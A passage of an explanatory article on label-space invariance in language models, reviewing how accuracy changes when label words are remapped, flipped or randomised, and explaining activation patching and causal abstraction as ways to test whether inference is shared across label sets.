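# Label-space invariance in language models: is the computation shared when the label words change?

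## What would it mean for a model to solve a task the same way under different labels?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, is a convenient case. A prompt for it can look like this:

```
Sentence 1: A man plays the guitar on a stage.
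Sentence 2: A man makes music.
true

Sentence 1: The museum closes on Mondays.
Sentence 2: Visitors can enter the museum every day.
false

Sentence 1: Two children run across a field.
Sentence 2: The children are asleep.
```

The right continuation is "false". The next prompt differs only in the words that follow the examples:

```
Sentence 1: A man plays the guitar on a stage.
Sentence 2: A man makes music.
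cat

Sentence 1: The museum closes on Mondays.
Sentence 2: Visitors can enter the museum every day.
dog

Sentence 1: Two children run across a field.
Sentence 2: The children are asleep.
```

Now the right continuation is "dog".

Each prompt contains demonstrations, which are inputs followed by their labels, and ends with a query, which is an input whose label is missing. A label word stands for a class. Here, "true" and "cat" both stand for the class of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second. A prompt's label space is its full set of label words, which is {true, false} in the first prompt and {cat, dog} in the second. "True" and "false" are the default labels for entailment, meaning the words normally used for that task.

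Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used this bare layout for much of their work, mostly with 16 demonstrations and no instruction that would reveal the task. They proposed and tested label-space invariance, the idea that a model uses the same computation on both prompts to decide whether the entailment holds, and that the two runs differ only where the model picks a word for the answer. A precise definition requires some background on how a language model is built.

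### From tokens to an answer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ which, with one letter changed, reads

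$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer during one run of the model is an activation.

The feed-forward part of the model works on each position separately. Only attention heads copy information between positions, from earlier tokens to the current one. Even a fairly small model like Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, with 32 in each of its 36 layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which one part of the model can affect another.

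Attention heads cannot use information from later positions, so the activations over the first demonstration are the same whatever query follows. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason the next token depends on it. The model multiplies the final vector at that position by what *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

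Because the final vector is a sum, the preference for one label over another is a sum too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, work with the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats (a margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as probable). They write it as

$$\text{margin} = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

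Here $e$ is the last token's input vector, $a_i$ the output of head $i$, $m_l$ the output of the feed-forward part of layer $l$, $w$ the direction along which the scores of the two labels differ, and $\rho$ the overall size of the final vector. The equation is an identity, so we can use it to check the measurements, but it is not evidence of how the model works. In Qwen3-4B, the sum of the measured parts matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

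After the final layer, the vector at the last position alone determines the output. In a middle layer it doesn't, because attention heads in later layers can still read from earlier positions, including those of "cat" and "dog" in the demonstrations. The two-stage hypothesis depends on these later reads, because they mean a model could represent "not entailed" at the last position in a middle layer and retrieve the label word for it afterwards.

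### Four ways to change the labels

Experiments on label words change the demonstrations in several ways that sound similar but test different things. Suppose there are four demonstrations, and only the first and third are entailed.

| Change | Labels in order | Do the labels still separate the classes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | true, false, true, false | Yes |
| Remapped | cat, dog, cat, dog | Yes |
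| Flipped | false, true, false, true | Yes, against the meaning of the words |
| Random | true, true, false, false | No |
| Uniform | true, true, true, true | No |

Label remapping consistently replaces each label word with another. The invariance hypothesis concerns this change, in which the classes stay the same and only their names differ. The model can no longer rely on the meaning of the label words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) relabelled "negative" and "positive" reviews as "foo" and "bar". They argue that a model can then succeed only by learning from the demonstrations which inputs go with which label.

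Flipped labels are the default labels swapped among the classes. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines flipping as a permutation of the label set, which also covers tasks with more than two classes. In three-way entailment, for example, "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". Because these words already have meanings, a flipped prompt sets the demonstrations against the model's prior knowledge. Swapping "foo" and "bar" creates no such conflict, because they have no prior meaning. Gao and Gao compare these cases by writing the same prompts in four versions: with arbitrary symbols, with rare words, with the concept's own words (such as "animal" and "food"), and with those last words swapped.

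Scores under flipped labels depend on whether the test labels are flipped too. Wei and colleagues leave the test labels unchanged, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations perfectly scores 0%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flips the test labels as well, so the same behaviour would score 100%.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) drew each demonstration's label uniformly from the correct label space, regardless of the input, and found that performance barely dropped. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition, where a model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it already knows, from task learning, where it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Random default labels allow task recognition but provide no mapping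 to learn, so the small drop is not evidence for invariance. Using "cat" and "dog" as labels for entailment requires at least some task learning, because no prior knowledge connects "cat" with entailment.

Min and colleagues also tried random English words as labels, but they paired those words with the inputs at random, so the experiment changed the label names and broke the mapping at the same time. Tao and colleagues cite this work for the observation that irrelevant label words sometimes do little harm. It bears only indirectly on consistent remapping.

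In a uniform-label prompt, every demonstration has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used eight demonstrations whose shared label was wrong for the query, and none of six models got more than 12% of the queries right on the main task. (The labels were "dog" and "cat", and the inputs were descriptions of dogs and cats, so the pair that is arbitrary for entailment was the default pair.) Because a uniform prompt has only one word in its label space, a model may correctly identify what the query describes and still have no demonstrated word for it. The failure is therefore a poor test of whether the model judged the query correctly.

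### The hypothesis as a composition

Write $E$ for the demonstrations, $q$ for the query and $L$ for the label space. The hypothesis is that the model's output has the form

$$\text{output} = v(f(E, q), L)$$

The inference function $f$ works out the answer to the task and returns some internal representation of it. The verbalization function $v$ turns that representation into a label word. For the query about the running children, $f$ returns whatever stands for "not entailed" inside the model, and $v$ turns it into "false" in one prompt and "dog" in the other. Invariance is the further claim that the result of $f$ does not depend on the label space. If $r$ is any remapping, and $r(E)$ the same demonstrations with their label words replaced, then

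$$f(r(E), q) = f(E, q)$$

$L$ has to specify which word goes with which class, because $v$ depends on that assignment and the bare set {cat, dog} doesn't include it. Tao and colleagues therefore treat the label space as a list in which one word belongs to the positive class and the other to the negative.

The equation also does not require $f$ to ignore the label words. The function could hardly ignore them, because in the "cat"/"dog" prompt the labels are the only direct evidence of how the demonstrations are grouped into classes. The same sentences, grouped differently, could serve a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction. The inference function may use the fact that two demonstrations share a label, but its result must be the same whatever that label is.

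The equation would hold even if $f$ only passed along a summary of the query's two sentences. That summary would not vary with the label words, but it would contain no answer, so the later layers, which can still attend to the demonstrations, would have to do the whole task. The hypothesis therefore requires the representation both to be independent of the label space and to contain an answer already.

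However, the hypothesis places few restrictions on how $f$ reaches its answer. Tao and colleagues use "inference function" to mean whatever process produces the answer, and they do not claim that a model carries out anything like logical inference on entailment data. Invariance would hold even if a model judged entailment by counting the words the two sentences share, as long as it did so under both label spaces.

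They also make the working assumption that $f$ and $v$ occupy largely separate ranges of layers, and that these ranges are about the same whatever the label words. The formula does not imply this, because a model could interleave the two functions, or finish $f$ in layer 12 with some labels and in layer 25 with others, and still compute the composition. The assumption matters because an experimenter needs a layer at which $f$ has finished and $v$ has not yet begun.

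### Equal accuracy, similar representations, interchangeable representations

"The model solves the task the same way" can be a stronger or weaker claim. The weakest version concerns only behaviour and requires equal accuracy under both label spaces. Tao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B reached 95.6% on the entailment dataset MultiNLI with "true"/"false" and 94.9% with "cat"/"dog". Two unrelated procedures could produce these accuracies, and could even make errors on different items.

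Unequal accuracy does not refute invariance either. Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 70.2% on the same comparison. The model may have inferred the answers equally well both times but had trouble expressing them in the unfamiliar words, in which case the drop comes from $v$ and the claim about $f$ stands. It may instead have failed to infer the right answers, and we can't determine which happened from accuracy alone.

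A stronger claim is that the internal representations are similar. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In a pilot study on Gemma-7B, Tao and colleagues trained one probe per layer to recover the entailment label from the last token's activation, using only runs with "true"/"false", and then applied those probes to runs with other label words. Accuracy stayed high in layers 15 to 20 and fell to chance in the last eight layers. This suggests that activations in the middle layers differ between classes in much the same way whichever label words are used, but that this is no longer so in the last layers. We would expect this if the model first applies an inference function and then a verbalization function. But a probe shows only that information is present. The pattern in the middle layers could be a by-product that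 no later layer uses, and Tao and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it.

The strongest of these claims is that the representations are causally interchangeable. To test this, we can copy the last token's activation from a run with "true"/"false" labels into the same place in a run with "cat"/"dog" labels. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, expressed as "cat" or "dog", its later layers can use the copied activation as they use their own. That result would show that the model uses the information in the activation, not just that the information is present.

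Even replaceability at layer 18 doesn't show that the earlier layers compute the answer in the same way. In principle, one set of heads could compute it for familiar labels and another for arbitrary ones, with both sets writing their answers in a common format. The result of $f$ would then be invariant, as the equation requires, but the steps behind it would differ. Showing that the steps are also shared would require finding that the same components perform the same functions under both label spaces.

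### Rival pictures

In one account, called infer-then-verbalize, the last position in the prompt holds an answer by the middle layers, and the later layers convert that answer into a label word.

A second possibility is a separate computation for each label set. With "true"/"false", the model could use what it learned about those words from ordinary text to go straight from the sentences to the token "true" or "false", without first computing a label-neutral answer. It can't do this with "cat"/"dog", so it might compare the query with the demonstrations instead. Tao and colleagues allow for this when accuracy is high with some label words and low with others, writing that the model "may employ different sets of abstractions" in the two cases. If the computations are separate, a probe trained on one label space should fail on the other, and an activation moved between the runs should either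 be useless or simply promote the word "true". The separation can also be partial. In Gao and Gao's experiments, meaningful label words added an influence of word meaning that was outside the mechanism used for arbitrary labels, so a model can share one route across label spaces and add another for some of them.

The remaining possibility is that the model looks up the label in the demonstrations. Gao and Gao studied simple two-class tasks, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food, in three base models of three to four billion parameters. They conclude that the model matches the class of the query to the classes of the demonstrations and copies the label beside the matching ones. A model that works this way need not first settle on an answer and then name it.

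A model that answers by lookup can still have an inference function, because to find the matching demonstrations it needs the class of each one, stored separately from the name of that class. At each label token, Gao and Gao found the identity of the label and, separately, the class of the sentence before it. For each task, a single direction in the residual stream represented the class, and it was the same for both labels. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by 0.08 nats, whereas a sentence of the opposite class moved it by 2.87. Little about the sentence other than its class affected the answer. This finding is about the two labels within a prompt, and does not by itself establish that the direction stays the same when another pair replaces "foo" and "bar".

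Lookup also requires the model to classify the query before it copies a label. In the formula, $f$ would then be the step that classifies the query, and $v$ would be the search through the demonstrations for the word that goes with that class. Lookup and infer-then-verbalize can therefore both contain a class representation free of label words, at the last position in the middle layers. Moving that representation from a "true"/"false" run into a "cat"/"dog" run could succeed under either account, since the model could use "not entailed" either as an answer to name or as the term to search for.

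## How much does accuracy change when the label words change?

Replacing the default labels with arbitrary words barely lowers accuracy in some language models but lowers it by as much as 25 percentage points in others. The drop depends on the model, the task, the words and the layout of the prompt. The first research on the question used random labels, and the results at first seemed to show that the labels in the demonstrations hardly affect the answer.

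### Do the labels in the demonstrations matter?

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They scored each model in two ways and counted the results as 12 models. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares those of the input given each label. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with only wrong labels could still be much better than none. With them, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) kept 97% of the benefit of correctly labeled demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

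Under the direct method, using random English words as labels gave scores 5 to 16 points lower than using random labels from the correct label space. Under the channel method, the difference was at most 2 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because a channel model only conditions on the label and never has to produce it. The result is consistent with the idea that naming an answer is a separate step, but the evidence is weak because the experiment paired the words with the inputs at random.

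They concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagreed after repeating the random-label experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt, and measured the log-likelihood of the correct label as well as accuracy. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.80 on AG News (news topics), 0.51 on SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), 0.22 on RTE (entailment) and 0.04 on MRPC (paraphrase). If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 0.51 means that the geometric mean of the correct label's probability falls by about 40%.

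Accuracy often did not reflect this effect, because a model can become much less certain and still prefer the same label. Among the Falcon models on SST-2, only the 40-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy. Kossen and colleagues give further reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It always used 16 demonstrations, but the harm from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. It included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more. On some tasks, the models may already have been close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

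Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models can learn something new from a prompt. They took private messages between two of them and had each model identify who wrote each message. No model could have learned these writing styles in pre-training, yet all but one did better than chance. So models can learn a new mapping in context, even if they don't always need to.

### Arbitrary and flipped labels

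Wei and colleagues either replaced the labels with unrelated words or flipped them, keeping the mapping consistent in both cases. They compared the two changes across five model families and seven tasks, mostly with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test questions per dataset.

Large models lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the default labels, while small models lost more. On RTE, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed near chance while PaLM-540B scored well above it, and code-davinci-002, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family, was the only one in that family to exceed 80% accuracy. In most cases, code-davinci-002 was about as accurate with digits, letters or names of fruit as with "foo" and "bar", and reversing which word went with which class made no consistent difference.

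Flipped labels were harder for models to follow. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 100%, text-davinci-002's accuracy against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly, but not completely, followed the demonstrations. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to chance. When Wei and colleagues also flipped the test labels, so that following the demonstrations counted as correct, text-curie-001 scored 74 points lower on SST-2 with flipped labels than with "foo" and "bar".

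They concluded that large models can override the meanings of words and that small models don't change their predictions in response to flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their experiments, small models did respond to flipped labels, and large ones never fully adapted. LLaMA-2-70B spread its probability more widely under flipped labels than under default ones on every task, and adding demonstrations no longer narrowed the gap by the time the prompt was full. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding. If accuracy is the measure, a model that gives the flipped answer with 60% probability has overridden the prior, but it is still much less certain than it would be with the default labels.

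The two groups mostly agree on arbitrary labels. Kossen and colleagues renamed "negative" and "positive" as "A" and "B", or as "B" and "A", and the models learned both versions about equally easily. The models needed more demonstrations than with the default labels but fewer than with flipped ones.

Instruction tuning made it easier for models to use meaningless labels but harder to use familiar labels against their meaning. Flan-PaLM-8B, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM-8B, beat the original by 9.6 points with "foo" and "bar". But with fully flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below guessing level, whereas PaLM models fell as low as 31%. So we can't predict from a model's success with "cat" and "dog" how it will handle "false" as the label for true statements.

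### Learning a task or learning its names

Pan and colleagues tested their distinction between task recognition and task learning on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. They compared three conditions. The first used correct default labels, and the second used random ones. The third replaced the labels with digits, letters or symbols, and its prompts contained no wording that revealed the task. Because even "0" was slightly associated with "negative", they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

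Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size and number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model (davinci) and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with the correct default labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly for entailment than for sentiment, which Pan and colleagues attribute to entailment being harder.

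Wei and colleagues, in contrast, found that on many tasks davinci lost more accuracy with unrelated labels than any other GPT-3 model. They had already grouped it with the small models because, like the rest of the GPT-3 family, it did not fall below chance accuracy when the labels were flipped. The two studies used different datasets, prompts and labels, so their results may not contradict each other, but neither establishes a fixed model size at which arbitrary labels begin to work.

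There is also some doubt about what the third condition measures. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might connect the patterns in the prompt to concepts from pre-training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. For example, a model that recognises entailment from the sentence pairs alone would only have to learn "cat" and "dog" as new names for two classes it already distinguishes. We would expect this under label-space invariance, but accuracy with abstract labels does not show whether a model has learned new names or a new task.

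One check by Wei and colleagues suggests that the models rely partly on familiar concepts. They kept the unrelated labels and replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. With every word replaced, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B were at chance on almost all datasets. The models still needed the meaning of the inputs, although a person would probably fail on such a prompt too. Meaning is not always necessary, however. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points when the inputs were lists of 16 numbers and a hidden linear threshold separated the classes.

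*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) followed the two abilities through pre-training and found that they compete. In-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. Average accuracy can therefore hide a shift from one ability to the other.

The models in these early comparisons date from 2023 or before, and newer models don't need to be as large to handle changed label words. PaLM-62B was near chance on RTE with "foo" and "bar" as labels and 16 demonstrations, eight per class. Gemma-2-27B, less than half its size, later reached 84.1% with the same labels and number of demonstrations, though in a different prompt layout.

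### Accuracy by label set

That later figure comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested four base models with seven label sets on each entailment dataset. They removed the "neutral" class from MultiNLI and ANLI, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The next table shows the MultiNLI accuracies in per cent, averaged over three draws of 16 demonstrations.

| Label words | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
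|---|---|---|---|---|
| true / false (default) | 88.9 | 84.2 | 93.9 | 95.6 |
| entailment / not entailment | 92.1 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 95.8 |
| yes / no | 85.6 | 82.0 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| good / bad | 83.4 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 95.0 |
| cat / dog | 70.2 | 69.1 | 91.2 | 94.9 |
| foo / bar | 77.0 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| black / white | 70.1 | 77.2 | 90.6 | 94.4 |

The test set had 300 questions, so Llama-3.1-70B got about two fewer right with "cat"/"dog" than with "true"/"false", and Gemma-7B got about 56 fewer. The two 7B models also differed in which arbitrary words worked better. Gemma-7B did better with "foo"/"bar" than with "black"/"white", while Mistral-7B did much better with "black"/"white".

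ANLI is a deliberately difficult entailment dataset, and the losses on it are larger.

| Label words | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true / false (default) | 72.3 | 67.9 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| entailment / not entailment | 69.3 | 58.9 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| yes / no | 72.1 | 65.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| good / bad | 67.6 | 60.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| cat / dog | 52.2 | 51.9 | 64.3 | 76.6 |
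| foo / bar | 60.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| black / white | 51.1 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 79.4 |

With "cat" and "dog" as labels, both 7B models scored close to chance on ANLI, and Tao and colleagues left them out of their intervention experiments on that dataset. The same change of words lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy by 2.7 points on MultiNLI but by 20.8 on ANLI, so the small drop on the easier dataset does not show that the model handles these labels well in general.

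These figures also depend on the prompt. Tao and colleagues tested Gemma-7B on RTE with 16 demonstrations. When the label directly followed the two sentences, the model scored 57.4% with "cat"/"dog" and 77.7% with "foo"/"bar". When they put "Label:" before the label, accuracy rose to 75.9% with "cat"/"dog" and fell to 63.3% with "foo"/"bar". They chose layouts and numbers of demonstrations by accuracy, aiming for more than 70%, so their tables describe fairly favourable conditions. They do not explain which properties of a label word help or hurt.

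Frequency in the training data may be one such property. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested the Pythia models on patterns built from random tokens, including a classification task with arbitrary labels. The models could follow patterns they are unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. Pan and colleagues likewise got better results with digits and letters than with symbols such as "@" and "#". Tao and colleagues found that Gemma-7B scored 81.0% on the four topics of AG News with the letters "a" to "d" and 57.2% with "foo", "bar", "baz" and "qux". Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy on ANLI was low with "cat" and "dog", which are very common words.

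### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

A little arithmetic shows how much room these accuracies leave. Let $p$ be the probability that the inference function gets the right answer, and $s$ the probability that the verbalization function then outputs the wrong one of the two label words. If these errors are independent,

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

The second term covers cases where the model infers the wrong answer but then picks the wrong word for it, and so outputs the correct label. If Gemma-7B makes no naming errors with "true" and "false" on MultiNLI, then $p = 0.889$. Its accuracy with "cat" and "dog" is 70.2% in the table. It would get this accuracy if it used the same inference but picked the wrong word 24% of the time, or if it used a different, worse inference with $p = 0.702$ and named every answer correctly.

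If changing the labels to "cat"/"dog" only made Gemma-2-27B worse at naming the class it had inferred, its naming error rate would have to be about 3% on MultiNLI and 30% on ANLI, so the rate can't be a constant attached to the two words. This isn't evidence against shared inference, because the model has to learn from the demonstrations which class "cat" stands for. On a harder dataset such as ANLI, we would expect it to misjudge the demonstrations more often, which would give it worse evidence about the names. It could then make many more naming errors on ANLI while using the same inference function for both label spaces.

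Equal accuracy is just as ambiguous. Llama-3.1-70B gets 4.4% of MultiNLI questions wrong with "true"/"false" and 5.1% wrong with "cat"/"dog". If two unrelated procedures made these errors independently, the model would give different answers to about 9% of the questions, despite its similar accuracies. Comparing answers question by question would therefore be a stricter test than comparing averages, but it would not be decisive. Two different procedures may fail on the same hard or badly labelled questions, and a model that uses the same inference for both label pairs can still give different answers if it sometimes picks the wrong word afterwards.

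The probabilities that Kossen and colleagues recommend measuring can change even when accuracy doesn't, but they don't separate inference from naming either. If "dog" is the label for "not entailed", a lower probability for "dog" may mean that the model favors the answer "not entailed" less strongly, or that it links "dog" to that answer less strongly. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to change the naming step while holding the inference fixed. Changing the label words in the prompt can't guarantee this, because they enter the model at its first layer and could affect all the computation that follows, including the inference.

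## How can swapping activations show that a computation is shared?

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies an activation from a run with the labels "true"/"false" into a run with the labels "cat"/"dog". This separates inference from naming, because the later layers then receive the inference from the first prompt and the label words from the second.

### The operation

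In the source run, the experimenter gives the model a prompt $x'$ and stores the last token's activation $z$ at some layer $l$. In the receiving run, she gives the model another prompt $x$, lets it compute normally up to layer $l$, overwrites the last token's activation with $z$, and lets the remaining layers finish. Then she reads the output. In the notation of Tao and colleagues, the output is

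$$\text{IntInv}(M, x, x', Z) = \tau\big(M_{Z \leftarrow z}(x)\big), \qquad z = \text{GetVals}(M, x', Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the place where the swap happens, GetVals looks up the value at that place in the source run, and $M_{Z \leftarrow z}$ is the model with that place fixed at $z$. The function $\tau$ returns the output token.

The swap leaves the model's weights unchanged, and $z$ is a vector that the model produced on a real prompt. An invented vector might make the later layers behave in ways that never occur in ordinary use. Using a vector from a real prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because $z$ would not normally appear after the receiving prompt's demonstrations.

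### What causal abstraction requires

The reasoning behind the method comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network stores $x + y$ at one location and $z$ at another, then adds the two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If we copy the activation at the first location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into this run, the hypothesis predicts an output of (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and for both locations, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

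*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out general conditions for a variable in the algorithm to correspond to some part of the network. There must be a map from the states of that part to the values of the variable. Many states may map to one value, so thousands of different vectors could all stand for "entailed". But the correspondence fails if two inputs produce the same state and the algorithm gives the variable a different value for each. Interventions must match too, so that putting the part into a given state changes the output just as setting the variable to the corresponding value would.

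For label words, the algorithm has one intermediate variable, the answer $f(E, q)$. Let $E'$ and $q'$ be the demonstrations and query of the source prompt, and $L$ the label space of the receiving prompt. The hypothesis then predicts

$$\text{IntInv}(M, x, x', Z) = v\big(f(E', q'), L\big)$$

The theory also allows an activation to contain information that the network doesn't use. In the addition example, the activation that holds $x + y$ may also carry traces of the third number, but if every swap has the predicted effect, the network isn't using those traces. Similarly, an activation from a "true"/"false" run could contain information about those two words without contradicting invariance, provided that the later layers don't use it.

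### One swap, four outcomes

Suppose the source prompt has "true"/"false" labels and ends with pair A:

```
Sentence 1: A chef slices an onion.
Sentence 2: Someone cuts a vegetable.
```

In the first run, the model outputs "true". The receiving prompt has "cat"/"dog" labels and ends with pair B, which claims that children running across a field are asleep. Without a swap, the model outputs "dog" for this prompt. We then copy the last token's activation from the first run into the second.

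If the output is still "dog", the swap transferred no usable answer. The model may not have computed the answer for pair A by that layer. Or it may hold the answer at another token position, or in a form that the later layers can't use after a "cat"/"dog" prompt. Those layers can still attend to pair B, which would explain why the output doesn't change.

If the output is "cat", the model has combined information from both runs. Only pair A is entailed, and only the receiving prompt uses "cat" for entailed pairs. On the two-stage hypothesis, the swap transferred the answer and the later layers renamed it. (A later section takes up the objection that the activation might carry the sentences of pair A rather than a finished answer.)

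If the output is "true", the simplest explanation is that the activation already encoded the source prompt's label word at that layer. The receiving prompt doesn't use "true" as a label, so nothing in its demonstrations would lead the later layers to output it. But the activation might have encoded only that the pair is entailed, and the later layers might have output "true" as the default word for that answer. A single "true" therefore does not prove that the activation encoded the word itself.

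Any other output word needs to be examined separately. On a news-topic task, for example, Tao and colleagues saw outputs such as "science" where the default label was "sci/tech". The swap had apparently transferred the answer, but the model expressed it in a word from neither label space. An unrelated word would instead suggest that the swap had disrupted the computation.

The order of outcomes across layers is as informative as any single outcome. If the model first infers an answer and then selects the label word for it, we would expect it to output "dog" after swaps in early layers, "cat" after swaps in middle layers and "true" after swaps in late layers. If the model instead uses a separate computation for each label set, its output should change directly from "dog" to "true" as the swaps move to later layers.

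### Why the experiment has this design

Tao and colleagues swap activations only at the last token. Attention heads can't read from later positions, so the swap doesn't change activations at earlier positions, and later layers can still read the "cat"/"dog" demonstrations. Swapping activations at the demonstrations too would bring in "true" and "false", and the experiment would no longer combine one run's answer with the other run's label words.

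But a last-token swap misses any answer held at another position. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on altered English in which a special token marks a verb as singular or plural. They took activations from a sentence with a plural subject, put them into the same sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the plural marker became more probable than the singular one. They repeated this at each layer and token position. Up to about layer 3, swaps worked at the subject's position, and after that they worked at the last token before the marker. Swapping only at the last token would have missed the information in the early layers, when it was still at the subject's position. A failed swap in an early layer of the "cat"/"dog" experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet inferred anything.

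The two prompts must also end with different test items. If both ended with pair A, the receiving run would output "cat" even if the copied activation had no effect. With pair B in the receiving prompt, the model will output "dog", the receiving prompt's own answer, if the copied activation has no effect, and this counts as a failure.

The two prompts need different answers as well as different items. If pair B were also entailed, the model would output "cat" before and after a successful swap, so we would see no effect. Tao and colleagues therefore choose pairs for which a successful swap must change the output. When the source run outputs "true", they select a receiving prompt on which the model outputs "dog".

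They select pairs by the model's outputs, regardless of the correct labels. If the model wrongly judges pair A to be not entailed, a successful swap has to transfer that wrong answer, so the flip rate can be high even when accuracy is not. Naming errors can still lower the flip rate. Suppose the model has misread the demonstrations and treats "dog" as the name for entailed pairs. After the swap, it may receive "entailed" from the source run, use it correctly, and output "dog". The swap then counts as a failure even though the inference is shared.

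Finally, Tao and colleagues repeat the swap at every layer except the last, because nobody knows in advance where inference ends and naming begins. They skip the last layer because replacing its activation amounts to replacing the output token. The layers where the swap works show only roughly where the inference happens. If swaps work at layer 18, the activation there contains what the later layers need, but the model may have finished the inference several layers earlier, and some of the layers on either side may contribute little.

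### The flip rate and its baseline

The flip rate is the share of interventions after which the model outputs the source run's answer in the receiving run's label words. For $N$ pairs of prompts,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IntInv}(M, x_i, x'_i, Z) = c_i\big]$$

where $c_i$ is the word that the hypothesis predicts, which is "cat" in the example, and the bracketed term counts 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

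The flip rate is a stricter version of interchange intervention accuracy, a measure from the causal abstraction literature. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all swaps that have the effect the algorithm predicts. If a two-class experiment pairs its prompts at random and uses the same label words in both, the answers agree in about half the pairs, and the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs. A swap that does nothing would therefore score about 50% on interchange intervention accuracy but have a flip rate of 0%.

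Tao and colleagues consider a flip rate of at least 70% adequate evidence for their hypotheses and at least 90% very strong evidence. They chose these thresholds themselves rather than deriving them from a statistical test. Comparing the rate with guessing is more useful. If a swap only erased the answer to pair B and left the model to choose between "cat" and "dog" at random, the flip rate would be about 50%. With 300 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so 70% would be far above guessing, but 55% could be due to chance.

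The theory requires every swap to work, and even a high flip rate falls short of that. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues used a stricter measure. They tried swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group in which every swap succeeded in both directions. The average success rate can be high even when this group is small. For example, if 20% of swaps failed at random, the largest such group would contain only about 20 of the 1,000 examples.

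The flip rate also needs a baseline, because swapping activations between prompts with different test items might fail for reasons unrelated to the label words. In Tao and colleagues' baseline, both runs use "true"/"false". The next table compares the two experiments when the source run outputs "true" and the receiving item is not entailed.

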